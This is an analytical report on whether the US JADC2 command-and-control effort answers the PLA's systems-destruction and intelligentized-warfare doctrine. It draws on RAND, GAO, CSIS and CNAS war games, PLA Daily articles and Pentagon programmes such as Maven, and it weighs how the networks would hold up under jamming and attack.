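# JADC2 as a US answer to China's intelligentized warfare and systems confrontation

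## How the Chinese military expects modern wars to be won

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and equipment that commanders use to learn what is happening, make decisions and direct forces. In 2019 the Pentagon began Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), an attempt to rebuild C2 around shared data and artificial intelligence and to connect US forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Its supporters often explain it as an answer to China. They are referring to a large body of writing by officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, who have argued for more than two decades that the side that breaks the other's networks wins modern wars.

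C2 runs as a loop, called the decision cycle, of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Suppose a destroyer is crossing the Philippine Sea. A radar satellite detects a large object on the water. A patrol aircraft identifies it as an enemy warship and tracks it. Officers at a headquarters decide that the ship is worth a missile, choose a battery within range and send the order. The battery fires, and a drone checks whether the ship is burning. If it isn't, the loop starts again. The loop has to run quickly because the ship keeps moving. At 30 knots, it covers five nautical miles in ten minutes and 60 in two hours. A jammed radio link or an officer who has to wait for approval from above slows the loop and helps the ship.

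### What the PLA took from Iraq and Kosovo

Chinese officers worked out much of their view of war by watching the United States fight. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a RAND Corporation study sponsored by US Pacific Command, traces the change to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and the 1999 Kosovo War, in which NATO bombed Yugoslavia. PLA analysts noticed the stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons, but the bigger lesson was that an army can lose without being annihilated. Yugoslavia's army came through the war relatively intact, and its government lost anyway because the forces could no longer work as a whole. In the Gulf War, coalition aircraft did wreck Iraqi columns retreating along the "Highway of Death", but on the Chinese reading, freeing Kuwait did not depend on that.

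Two terms came out of this, and English-language accounts easily confuse them. Systems confrontation describes modern war as a contest between operational systems, the networks of command, reconnaissance, strike, information and support forces that each side assembles for a campaign. Single units or weapons no longer decide much by themselves. System destruction warfare is a theory of how to win such a contest. Under this theory, a side paralyses the enemy's operational system by striking the parts and links on which it depends, so that the enemy, in the words of one PLA text, "loses the will and ability to resist". A general could accept the description but reject the theory, for instance by planning to wear the other side down over years.

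PLA textbooks describe a networked force as worth more than the sum of its parts, or 1 + 1 > 2, because a radar and a missile battery that share data can do things neither could do alone. But if one subsystem fails badly, the force can become worth less than the sum of its parts, or 1 + 1 < 2. For example, a battery that has come to rely on another unit's radar cannot aim when that radar stops working. The integration that makes a modern force strong is therefore also the target. This is why PLA writers put information dominance (having far better information than the enemy throughout a war) ahead of control of the air, which they regard as the precondition for success in twentieth-century wars. One text gives the order as information first, then air and outer space, then land and sea.

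### The parts of an operational system, and where to hit them

Most of the texts that Engstrom read divide an operational system into five components. The command system directs the other four through command posts and their information networks. The firepower strike system includes the weapons on aircraft, ships and missile launchers, as well as those of ground troops. The information confrontation system attacks enemy networks and defends friendly ones, while the reconnaissance intelligence system collects data from space, air, sea and ground. The support system covers logistics, equipment and communications. Some texts count four components and others seven, mostly by merging or splitting the same functions. PLA planners would assemble the system for one campaign against one enemy, and most of it does not exist in peacetime.

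Chinese planners are supposed to use the same template to analyze an opponent. They first work out how much each part contributes to the whole, and so where the bottlenecks are. They can then choose among four kinds of target, which Engstrom lists in rough order of importance. He gives no American examples of these targets, so the ones below are this report's own illustrations.

- Information flow comes first, because every other function depends on it. PLA writers want to cut data links and hit key network sites, above all those that feed commanders, until units are "information isolated". For the United States this could mean the satellite link between a carrier group and its headquarters in Hawaii. In the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, analysts judge that China is probably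 developing jammers against satellite communications, including the extremely high frequency bands that US forces use.
- Essential elements are the capabilities without which the system stops being a system, such as command, reconnaissance or firepower. A carrier group gets much of its long view from a handful of E-2D Hawkeye radar planes. Shoot those down and the fighters and missiles still work, but they have far less to aim at.
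- Structure means the physical nodes of an entire network. An American example would be the runways, radars and satellite ground stations spread across Japan and Guam. Engstrom points out that this is the expensive option, since it could take a great many successful precision strikes over a wide area.
- Timing and tempo are targets too. PLA texts describe every operational system as repeating a "reconnaissance-control-attack-evaluation" process, which is the decision cycle under another name. Say US commanders have picked a destroyer to fire at a Chinese ship, and a missile hits the destroyer just before the order arrives. They have to notice the loss, find another shooter and begin the cycle again.

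Elements and structure overlap, and the Chinese texts give few details on either. None of the four requires sinking the US Pacific Fleet.

Engstrom built this account inductively from published Chinese newspapers, journal articles, defence white papers and textbooks for future senior officers, many written by generals. These sources are good evidence of how the PLA teaches war but weaker evidence of how it would fight one, because secret plans may differ and the writers disagree with one another. Engstrom also warned that much of the system was aspirational. The PLA at that time still described itself as not fully mechanized, and its texts listed early-warning satellites that China did not have. Eight years later, some of those gaps have closed. According to the Department of War, China now has infrared satellites that can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds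 of launch.

### What AI is supposed to add

The theory in those texts belongs to what the PLA calls informatized warfare, which is organised around networks and information. Intelligentized warfare is its term for the next stage, in which AI is used throughout sensing, deciding and fighting. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) identifies the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* as the point where doctrine shifted. That edition, a textbook from China's National Defense University, treats AI, autonomy and big data as essential to future war.

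Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng explain the practical difference between the stages in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a November 2026 article from *PLA Daily* on 中国军网, the military's news website. *PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The three write that informatization gave commanders real-time data and connected their forces, but people still had to process the data and became the bottleneck. They propose putting AI inside the "OODA" loop, an American acronym for observe, orient, decide, act, so that the whole system decides faster.

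*研究军事、研究战争、研究打仗丨智能化手段重塑指挥节点击破逻辑*, a *PLA Daily* article by He Yang, Xu Kun and Liu Xueyong published on 中国军网 in July 2026, describes how this would work in combat by following the hunt for an enemy command post around the loop. The first difficulty is finding the post, because a modern headquarters may have no distinctive appearance and decoys can imitate it. The article therefore calls for learning models that search for a headquarters' behaviour, namely the rhythm of its decisions, the paths its messages follow and the pattern of its radio emissions. A command post can stay silent for a while, but once it transmits, a network of sensors picks up its track again. The model combines many weak signs into a probability instead of relying on one clear sighting.

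In the next stage, decision, approvals that used to happen one after another would run in parallel, with algorithms assigning the weapon, planning its route and working out how to get past the defences at the same time. During the attack, the software would keep revising the plan as the command post moves, and swarming weapons would divide up the work. The stated aim is to make the enemy's system lose its ability to decide, rather than to destroy it physically. According to the paper, a small warhead on the right module might do as much as a heavy one. This is system destruction warfare with a shorter decision cycle. It is also entirely prospective, and the paper names no fielded system, exercise or test result.

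The Department of War has somewhat firmer findings. Its analysts say that big data and AI are central to Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, the PLA's core operational concept, because they can process information fast enough to guide operations. They judge that the PLA is almost certainly working to add AI to its wargames, and they describe Chinese investment in low-orbit satellites that automatically detect and track objects, a capability directly relevant to the destroyer in the Philippine Sea. China's official goal for 2027 is to accelerate mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together, which suggests that its leaders consider all three unfinished.

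The PLA has not fought a war in decades, and its leaders also hope that realistic simulations and predictive models can make up for their officers' lack of experience, according to FPRI (2025), a US think tank. The PLA is still learning from other countries' wars, now about AI, as it learned about precision bombs from the Gulf War in 1991. *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, a *South China Morning Post* report by Liu, describes a *PLA Daily* commentary that treated the 2026 US-Israeli campaign against Iran as a turning point for AI-driven warfare and urged the PLA to speed up.

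### May a machine replace the commander?

On 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping, chairman of the Central Military Commission, told the Politburo that China must strengthen the military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and gradually build an intelligentized military system. According to the state news agency's readout, 新华网's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), he also demanded absolute party control of the armed forces and a deeper fight against corruption. The readout does not cover who or what should make decisions in such a system.

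The PLA's own newspaper maintains that winning modern wars will still depend on human commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles explicitly leaving the final decision to a human commander when AI was involved rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. In these articles, machines sort data and draft options, but people make the decision because no algorithm can bear responsibility for a war. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so statements reserving the decision for humans grew only slightly faster than coverage of the subject. Lim counted keywords and did not read each article closely. Since nothing appears in the paper without authorisation, the counts reflect the PLA's public position, not what officers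 privately think.

Lim cites a different view from Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and argued in March 2026 that Beijing may look to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* raises the possibility that leaders facing persistent corruption at the top could also use AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers. The timing lends the idea some support. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six officers Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 remains, and he made his career in discipline inspection.

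Lim sees the purges and the turn to AI as a single bet by Xi, and expects it to go badly because officers who have seen their superiors purged will report what the leadership wants to hear. Their inflated readiness reports will then go into the AI systems that are supposed to correct for unreliable people. *PLA Daily* writers often discuss skewed training data with some sophistication, and they also discuss fabricated reports, but Lim found no article connecting the pressure of the purges to the data that military AI depends on.

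The argument about Xi's motive is conjecture, and the July speech doesn't confirm it. The argument about data is more persuasive, and Lim carefully limits it to software that advises commanders using readiness, logistics and personnel reports. AI that would replace a commander is the most exposed to bad data because it relies on these reports, which officers may distort to protect their careers. Software that finds ships or tracks submarines is among the least exposed because it learns mostly from sensors.

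"The commander decides" can also mean very different things. The November article in 中国军网 expects people to move from approving each step ("in the loop") to supervising ("on the loop") and possibly, in the end, to standing outside the loop. Commanders would write rules of engagement in advance, and many "micro decision centres" would act on them. The article still requires final human control, with a person taking over whenever the system's confidence is low. But writing the rules for a strike months in advance is quite a different kind of authority from approving the strike itself. The article also warns that the effects of poisoned data or a single failed node could spread through automated decisions until the whole system collapses, which is essentially what system destruction warfare aims to do to an enemy.

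### Doctrine and ability

The PLA may not be able to fight the way its writers describe. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a November study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, drew on written sources and on interviews with military operators and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, including some who had dealt with the PLA directly. Several of the weaknesses it identifies affect the decision cycle. A PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, who could disagree in combat and slow the response. The services would probably struggle to fight jointly in a major war, although standing joint commands should help over time. The PLA could also have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, engaging and assessing unplanned targets such as the mobile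 command post in the July article.

Corruption makes the PLA's ability to fight this way harder to judge, perhaps for Beijing as well. Jones and colleagues list defective equipment, falsified training certificates and fabricated maintenance books among the likely problems, which fits Lim's worry about the data the machines will learn from. Jones and colleagues deliberately focused on weaknesses to balance studies that dwell on Chinese strengths. They acknowledge that the PLA has improved in almost every area and that any military would find such a war hard. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, describes a long-running argument among specialists over whether the PLA can carry out modern operations at all.

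The Department of War is more worried. It counts more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance and reconnaissance, and judges that PLA strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, which includes Guam. This is compatible with the CSIS findings because the two assessments largely cover different targets. Hitting a moving destroyer, or a headquarters that relocates every few hours, requires the fast, flexible cycle that the PLA may not have. Runways, fixed radars and satellite ground stations don't move, so planners can work out how to strike them years ahead.

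## What JADC2 is and how far China explains it

JADC2 is a plan for how US forces should share information and give orders. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) describes an approach that "transcends any single capability, platform, or system". The summary is an eight-page public version of a fuller, partly classified strategy. The Army, Navy and Air Force keep their own programmes, and JADC2 sets shared data standards and priorities for them.

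Suppose a Navy patrol aircraft finds a Chinese destroyer, and the nearest missile that could hit it belongs to the Army. In many US operations centres, the aircraft's report arrives on one system and the missile battery's status on another. An analyst reads both and types the details into a third while the destroyer keeps moving. Officials call this the "swivel chair" method, according to *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

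Under JADC2, the systems would pass the data to each other, and software would suggest which weapon to use. Pentagon officials have compared this to Uber, which matches a rider with a driver by distance and travel time. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), a briefing for members of Congress, repeats the comparison and points out that Uber relies on mobile and Wi-Fi networks. An enemy could try to jam the networks JADC2 relies on, a problem Uber doesn't usually face.

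### Sense, make sense, act

The strategy divides C2 into three functions, which together make up most of the decision cycle. "Sense" means collecting data from every domain, combining it and sharing it. The data would stay in many separate databases, joined by common interfaces that the Pentagon calls a data fabric. "Make sense" means working out from the data what the enemy is doing and may do next. AI would be used mostly at this stage, with machines pulling data straight from the sensors and processing it so that commanders understand the situation sooner. "Act" means making a decision and sending it to the forces. People still decide, with the help of planning software. The strategy also calls for mission command, in which commanders give subordinates an aim and let them choose how to achieve it, so that they can carry on when communications fail.

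The work falls under five lines of effort:

- Data: common labels and interfaces, so that an Army computer can read a Navy radar track.
- People: training, doctrine and the question of who may decide what. The Pentagon expects AI tools to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", meaning that a commander approves certain responses before the event that triggers them. Writers in *PLA Daily* now propose something similar.
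- Technology: communications networks and planning tools, without single points of failure.
- Nuclear forces: cooperation with the separate systems that warn and order them. The public summary gives this one sentence.
- Allies: a shared picture of the battlefield, which partners can see and act on.

A cross-functional team of senior officers and civilians oversees JADC2. The deputy secretary of defense chartered it in January 2020, and its members come from the services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in each region or specialty) and other agencies. The team can set requirements and recommend where money should go. The services run their own projects: the Army's Project Convergence, the Navy's Project Overmatch and the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System.

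The idea has changed since 2019. Officials first promoted it as connecting "every sensor to every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard this as unrealistic and unhelpful. In 2023 the Pentagon added "Combined" to the front of the name, making it CJADC2. Margie Palmieri, a Pentagon AI official, said the department wanted to signal that it fights alongside allies (Demarest, 2023, *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*). In October 2024 the team finally listed 12 functions that systems under CJADC2 should perform, such as tracking a target continuously and generating possible plans.

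### The case for China

The 2022 summary opens by warning of "agile adversaries" who try to impede American C2 and, where possible, deny it. This is close to how PLA textbooks describe system destruction warfare. The US military had good reason to know the theory, because US Pacific Command had sponsored RAND's study of it, which came out the year before JADC2 began.

The Congressional Research Service explicitly links JADC2 to China. It says China and Russia spent 20 years watching how the United States fights and looking for ways around its strengths. China in particular built forces that could stop the United States from massing troops and supplies near a war, and could threaten the tankers, spy planes and command aircraft that US air power depends on. The Pentagon concluded that it would have to attack from several domains at once to complicate the enemy's targeting, and that its existing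 command and control could not coordinate such attacks.

The briefing cites a 2010 think-tank report for this account of Chinese modernisation. It describes a threat mainly from long-range missiles, air defences, jamming and cyberattack, and hardly mentions Chinese military AI. The dates also count against intelligentized warfare as an original cause of JADC2. The Chinese textbook that marks the shift in doctrine appeared in 2020, a year after JADC2 began, although PLA officers may well have discussed the idea earlier. Multi-Domain Precision Warfare is an even weaker candidate, since the Pentagon first reported it in 2022. If either concept influenced the other, JADC2 could just as easily have influenced the Chinese one.

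The most dramatic evidence comes from a classified war game in October 2020, in which the Pentagon tested a draft Joint Warfighting Concept, its general plan for how the services would fight together. One scenario was a battle for Taiwan, according to Defense One's *'It Failed Miserably'*. The US side gathered its ships and aircraft so that they could support one another, which made them easy to find and hit. It also lost access to its networks almost immediately. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plan had assumed US forces would have the information dominance they had enjoyed since the first Gulf War, and asked what would happen if that information was unavailable from the beginning.

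In July 2021 Hyten issued four directives to the services, covering how to supply forces under attack, how to combine fire from many places, JADC2, and information advantage, which he called the sum of the other three. Defense News reported that he also described a new way for units to fight. A unit cut off from headquarters would follow its orders using the best information it had, then "pop up", reconnect long enough to gather fresh data, and return to the threat area to fire again.

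The game is good evidence that the prospect of war with China shaped what the Pentagon asked of JADC2. It cannot explain why JADC2 began, because the department had set out the goals in 2019 and the cross-functional team was nine months old when the game took place. The game tested the warfighting concept, not JADC2 itself. It is also indirect evidence about the PLA, because stand-ins played the opponents and Hyten could only suppose that America's real competitors had studied the United States even harder. He named both China and Russia as the countries that had been watching.

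### Reasons that have little to do with China

The public summary of the JADC2 strategy does not name China. This is only weak evidence that China was not a motive, since the classified strategy may name it, but other documents give reasons for JADC2 that would apply against almost any enemy. GAO traces the concept to Pentagon concerns that most units lacked the data to find large numbers of targets and act on them quickly, and that the services kept building systems without enough planning for how they would share data.

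Both complaints were old. Army networks could not connect to Navy or Air Force ones because each service had developed its own. In 2006, GAO criticised the management of an earlier attempt at a common network, the Global Information Grid. Land, air and maritime commanders each drew up their own plan, and their staffs often coordinated by telephone. Under joint doctrine, commanders planned air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, which would be slow against any navy's moving ships, not just China's.

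American interest in faster command also goes back to the Cold War. In the 1980s the Army and Air Force faced a Soviet tank force larger than their own. Their answer, AirLand Battle, was to find Soviet reinforcements far behind the front and strike them before they arrived. This required a radar plane that could track ground vehicles, a long-range missile, and command posts where officers could decide sooner, all of which the Pentagon set out to acquire. The Congressional Research Service presents JADC2 as a later stage of the same development, made possible by cheaper sensors and more computing power.

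Russia remains a separate concern. The Army developed C2 Fix, a recent short-term repair to its command network, in response to lessons from the war in Ukraine, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). C2 Fix gives units equipment to move their command posts and set them up again quickly.

The Pentagon would have had to fix its incompatible networks even if China had never written about systems confrontation. China most plausibly made the work more urgent and raised the standard it had to meet. Re-entering data by hand between systems and taking three days to produce a plan are wasteful but survivable against an enemy that can't reach the headquarters or jam its satellites. They look much worse against an enemy that can do both. Still, none of these documents shows an official choosing JADC2 because of what PLA theorists had written. They show officials worrying about Chinese weapons,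 and PLA theory explains the purpose of those weapons rather well.

### Faster than whom?

The strategy aims to act "inside an adversary's decision cycle," which means completing one's own cycle before the enemy completes theirs, so that the enemy keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. The PLA's hopes for AI are expressed in similar language, but this is poor evidence that one side was answering the other, because *PLA Daily* articles about speeding up the "OODA" loop are themselves using an American acronym.

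Officials' public statements are less specific about China than the press coverage of them. When the summary came out in March 2022, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said JADC2 was meant to let US forces share information and decide much faster while an enemy interferes, so they could quickly use everything they have against "specific threats". He didn't name the threats, and reporters at C4ISRNet, a trade publication, added the reference to Russia and China.

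Much the same happened in February 2024, when the Pentagon announced a first basic version of CJADC2, or "minimum viable capability". It tied together existing software and data feeds, and combatant commands were already using it. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had told the department to deliver it six months earlier. Officials presented this as a signal to China, according to Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*. But the article quotes Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the experiments behind the new version, as describing a pace "rivaling any potential competitor that we could have". The reference to China is in Demarest's paraphrase. The paraphrase may be accurate, but a message sent in 2024 is weak evidence about a decision made in 2019.

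China's fast long-range missiles are one specific reason for haste, because they leave less time to respond. Hyten mentioned hypersonic missiles when he explained why forces could no longer safely bunch together. Yet most of the gains in speed that officials report have come elsewhere. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told GAO that tools from the Pentagon's experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. Officers of the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation based in North Carolina, said that their targeting team had handled 55 targets a day in one operation and might reach 5,000 a day with advanced AI.

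In 2026 the United States used Maven Smart System, a command platform made by Palantir, to help strike thousands of targets in Iran in quick succession. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that commanders who once waited hours for satellite images now get them in minutes, with the targets already detected. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Basically, we need to make better decisions faster with data." The Pentagon wants this speed against any opponent, and China is the most demanding case.

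### What the Pentagon has delivered

Progress so far is uneven. For its 2025 review, GAO interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands and found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding investment in CJADC2 or tracking its progress. GAO warned that without clear direction, the services and commands would go on pursuing their projects "largely in isolation" and might reach the goal slowly or never. Several commands could not explain how their work contributed to it. Indo-Pacific Command, which would run a war with China, was among those asking for guidance on what to put first.

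Some of the obstacles were matters of policy rather than technology. Officials blamed secrecy rules for some of the longest delays in sharing data, and the cross-functional team has no power to change those rules. The United States may have data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, but it can't put them on the same network if they have no agreement with each other. GAO also found successes, including an experiment that joined two large data systems so that planners could see a plan's supply problems immediately instead of piecing the information together from documents and slides. But there was no good system for passing on such lessons. The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the third, on a framework, saying that its existing process for managing related programmes would meet that need as it matured.

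In July 2025 the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* examined one of the five lines of effort, sharing with allies. It credited the department with progress but found that allies still connected through separate networks, whereas the strategy's ideal is that every approved partner can see and act on the others' data. The Air Force was building the new connections without having clearly defined what a minimum working version had to do.

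The Army has moved faster on equipment than on planning. It has given C2 Fix to three divisions and part of a fourth, and it hopes to put the full replacement, Next Generation Command and Control, into 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. In August 2026 GAO found that the Army had no detailed schedule of which units would get the network each year and no estimate of its lifetime cost. It had identified about $3.3 billion in costs through fiscal 2026. Six weeks later the Army gave the defence company Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the network to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

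The Pentagon is relying on Maven for the joint headquarters. In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone of our strategy" for CJADC2, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Feinberg ordered an acceleration plan and a study of whether one manager should run the whole effort. He told officials to make Maven a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September. In 2021, by contrast, the Joint Staff insisted that JADC2 would have no single programme or budget line. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Maven became "the" C2 platform, the Pentagon could be locked into Palantir for a decade.

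The Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion in fiscal 2027 for the programme that pays for Maven and related software, up from about $240 million the year before. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), the budget papers describe the aim as moving beyond "fragmented deployments". With that phrase, the Pentagon acknowledges much of what GAO had found a year earlier.

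When reporters asked in August how far CJADC2 integration had progressed across the commands, a Pentagon official gave no direct answer and said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users. Stanley said that month that it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. That is real progress in reducing the number of systems staff have to switch between, at least inside headquarters. But the Army's new network runs on Anduril's Lattice software and the joint headquarters increasingly run on Palantir's, so a Navy sighting sent to an Army missile battery may still have to pass from one company's system to the other's.

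## Would JADC2 survive an attack on its networks?

Suppose the Pentagon finishes the job, and a Navy sighting reaches an Army missile battery within seconds. In a war with China, that connection would itself become a target. The argument that JADC2 is the right answer to such an attack has three premises:

1. China would attack US command networks first.
2. The way US forces exercise command today would fail under that attack.
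3. Connecting all the sensors and weapons, with AI to speed up decisions, would fix the problem.

There is good evidence that China would attack the networks, and fair evidence that US command would suffer badly. The claim that more connection would solve this problem is much harder to defend.

### The opening attack

China has bought the forces that its textbooks call for. *China C4ISR and Counter-Intervention*, Dahm's (2024) testimony to a US congressional commission, predicted that the PLA would open a war by attacking the networks that US and allied forces use to communicate, find targets and receive orders, functions the military abbreviates as C4ISR. Dahm, a PLA specialist at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, expects satellite jamming and cyberattacks first, then missiles aimed at command centres, satellite ground stations and undersea cables as the war grows. Since 2020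 China has built six more facilities for tracking and jamming satellite signals, in Tibet, near Shanghai and on Hainan Island.

Part of the damage to the network would come from US forces' fear of being found. A US ship that transmits to a satellite may give away its position and draw a missile. If the captain switches the transmitter off to avoid this, the ship loses the link even without Chinese jamming. The ship could use decoys that transmit from somewhere else, but Dahm thinks China's newest satellites may be able to expose them. These satellites fly in lines of three, probably so that one can detect a signal and the next can photograph the spot to see whether a ship is there.

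The PLA is more likely to jam or hack JADC2's networks than to strike them physically, because physical strikes carry more risk for Beijing. Even a cyberattack has a drawback, since the PLA can no longer spy on a network it has shut down.

### What happened in the war games

*More than Half the Battle* (Dougherty, 2021) provides some of the fullest public evidence on how US command would cope. Chris Dougherty, who helped write the Pentagon's 2018 defence strategy, and his colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran more than ten war games over 18 months. The games were set around 2030, mostly in Taiwan or the Baltic states. One team commanded US and allied forces, another commanded Chinese or Russian forces, and adjudicators decided the outcome when they clashed. After the pandemic moved the games online, the organisers could also control what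 each team saw and whom it could talk to.

Most of the Chinese and Russian teams used similar attacks. They jammed the signals going up to US communications satellites, broke into the networks that manage US transport and air operations, and sent GPS-guided weapons off course with false signals. They used lasers and jammers to blind US satellites over parts of the battlefield. Chinese teams cut undersea cables where they come ashore, which often left Taiwan, Japan, Guam and Hawaii dependent on satellite links that were easier to jam. One team released fake videos of Taiwan's president surrendering.

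When the jamming worked, the US force broke up into small single-service groups that could talk only to units within line-of-sight radio range. The Chinese and Russian teams gained the advantage in "nearly every scenario" in which the US teams used current concepts. US players found workarounds, but generally too late to change the result. The Pentagon's own game in October 2020 had gone much the same way.

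The attackers never managed a total blackout, and one player pointed out that nobody can jam every frequency all the time. But they didn't need a total blackout. Harrison (2021), in a paper on battle networks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, likewise argues that partly successful attacks can have large effects. The Chinese teams also held back in places. They debated at length whether to hit bases in Japan, because they feared bringing Japanese forces fully into the war, and no team physically attacked a GPS satellite.

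A war game can expose a weakness that planners missed or show how one loss leads to the next, but it can't give the odds of losing a real war. The same organisers ran all ten or so games, so these were not independent trials, and the people playing the PLA were not PLA officers. The organisers also had to decide how well the jamming worked. Dahm doubts that anyone can judge from public sources how effective it would be against the most advanced US equipment, because that depends on protections built into the receiver. If the organisers overrated Chinese jammers, the US teams lost more easily than they should have.

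The games also tested the US concepts of around 2020. The services have since begun spreading aircraft, ships and marines across more, smaller sites, according to Kim's 2026 chapter in *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare*, published by a Pentagon institute in Hawaii. But Kim also writes that US forces must assume an enemy will degrade their networks early in any conflict.

### Four links and a shared layer

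A calculation with invented numbers shows why connecting more things could help or go wrong. Suppose a strike on a destroyer needs four links: a sensor finds the ship, a radio link carries the report, a headquarters picks a weapon, and a battery fires. Each link survives the enemy's attack with probability 0.5. The strike needs all four, so its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

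If each link has three independent options, and any sensor can reach any radio, any headquarters and any battery, a link fails only when all three of its options fail, which happens 12.5% of the time. The strike then works 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.875 of the time, or about 59%. The argument for JADC2 is that this improvement comes entirely from being able to swap one option for another, without making any radio or missile tougher.

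But the swapping depends on something like common software, a satellite relay or the service that lets one machine recognise another. If all twelve options rely on one shared data layer that survives only half the time, the figure drops to about 29%.

Even 29% is nearly five times 6%, so a fragile network is still better than none in this example. But China could shift its effort from the scattered sensors and batteries to the shared layer. If it reduced the layer's chance of survival below about 11%, the connected force would do worse than the single chain. The options also may not be independent, since one jammer can silence three radios that use the same band.

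The strike is much more likely to succeed if units can carry on without the shared layer. Suppose that when the layer fails, they can still reach two options at each link by short-range radio. The strike then works about 32% of the time without the layer and 59% with it, for an average of about 45%.

The Pentagon intends to build what Kim and others call "kill webs", in which other sensors, links and weapons automatically take over from any that fail. A kill web with no shared weak point would be the 59% case. Kim accepts that joining more systems together gives an enemy more places to attack, and that allies with weaker cybersecurity could put everyone's data at risk. The Pentagon wants JADC2 to have no single points of failure, but it also wants "universal and continuous information sharing". Maven could become a shared weak point if its local copies stop working when an enemy cuts them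 off.

AI is supposed to shorten the delay at each link. *The Siren Song*, a 2023 commentary by Metrick, another CNAS researcher, illustrates the benefit with notional figures. A missile flies 1,000 nautical miles at six times the speed of sound towards a target that moves about every 20 minutes. If collecting data and getting approval take five minutes, the strike fails more than half the time. If they take one minute, it succeeds more than three-quarters of the time. The four-minute difference matters so much because the flight alone takes 15 to 17 minutes.

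Metrick concludes that front-line units should fight with as little data as possible and make more decisions themselves. A supporter of JADC2 could use the same figures to argue for automating the headquarters. Both approaches would save time when the networks are not being jammed, but under jamming, a unit that needs one report to fire has an advantage over software that has to combine five.

Speed also doesn't help if the data are false. A commentary in Breaking Defense, a trade publication, argues that AI tools advising a central decision maker will be wrong far more often when an enemy withholds or manipulates their information. US teams in the CNAS game used deception too, planting false data for the hackers they expected in their transport and air-operations networks.

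### Fighting with damaged networks

Dougherty thinks the Pentagon should stop trying to regain information dominance and aim for "degradation dominance" instead. US forces would learn to fight well enough with damaged networks, and would show that they could damage China's networks in proportion. Chinese leaders would then have less reason to expect that an attack on US networks would win the war. He compares this to night fighting. US forces fought poorly at night from the Second World War to Vietnam. The Pentagon then bought night-vision equipment and trained hard with it, and by the Gulf War US forces preferred to fight in the dark.

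Units would need to switch between "tight" and "loose" command. Under today's tight command, a pilot who spots a missile launcher and wants an Army battery to hit it must send the request up through the Air Force to a joint headquarters, which passes it down through the Army. Under loose command, the pilot asks the battery directly. Translating devices carry the message over whatever radios still work, and the battery accepts a less exact target position. Commanders in the CNAS games went back to tight command for scarce hypersonic missiles and for strikes on Chinese or Russian territory.

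CNAS also ran a computer model of the idea thousands of times, with US and allied forces hunting Russian ground troops in Latvia. The loose designs found more enemy forces and delivered more weapons against mobile targets than the tight one. The gain looks modest, though, because the results for weapons delivered all fall between 86% and 97%. Loose command made little difference against fixed targets such as airfields. Dougherty expects the broad result to hold for Chinese troop ships off Taiwan. However, distances in the Pacific are far greater and would be hard to bridge with short-range radios.

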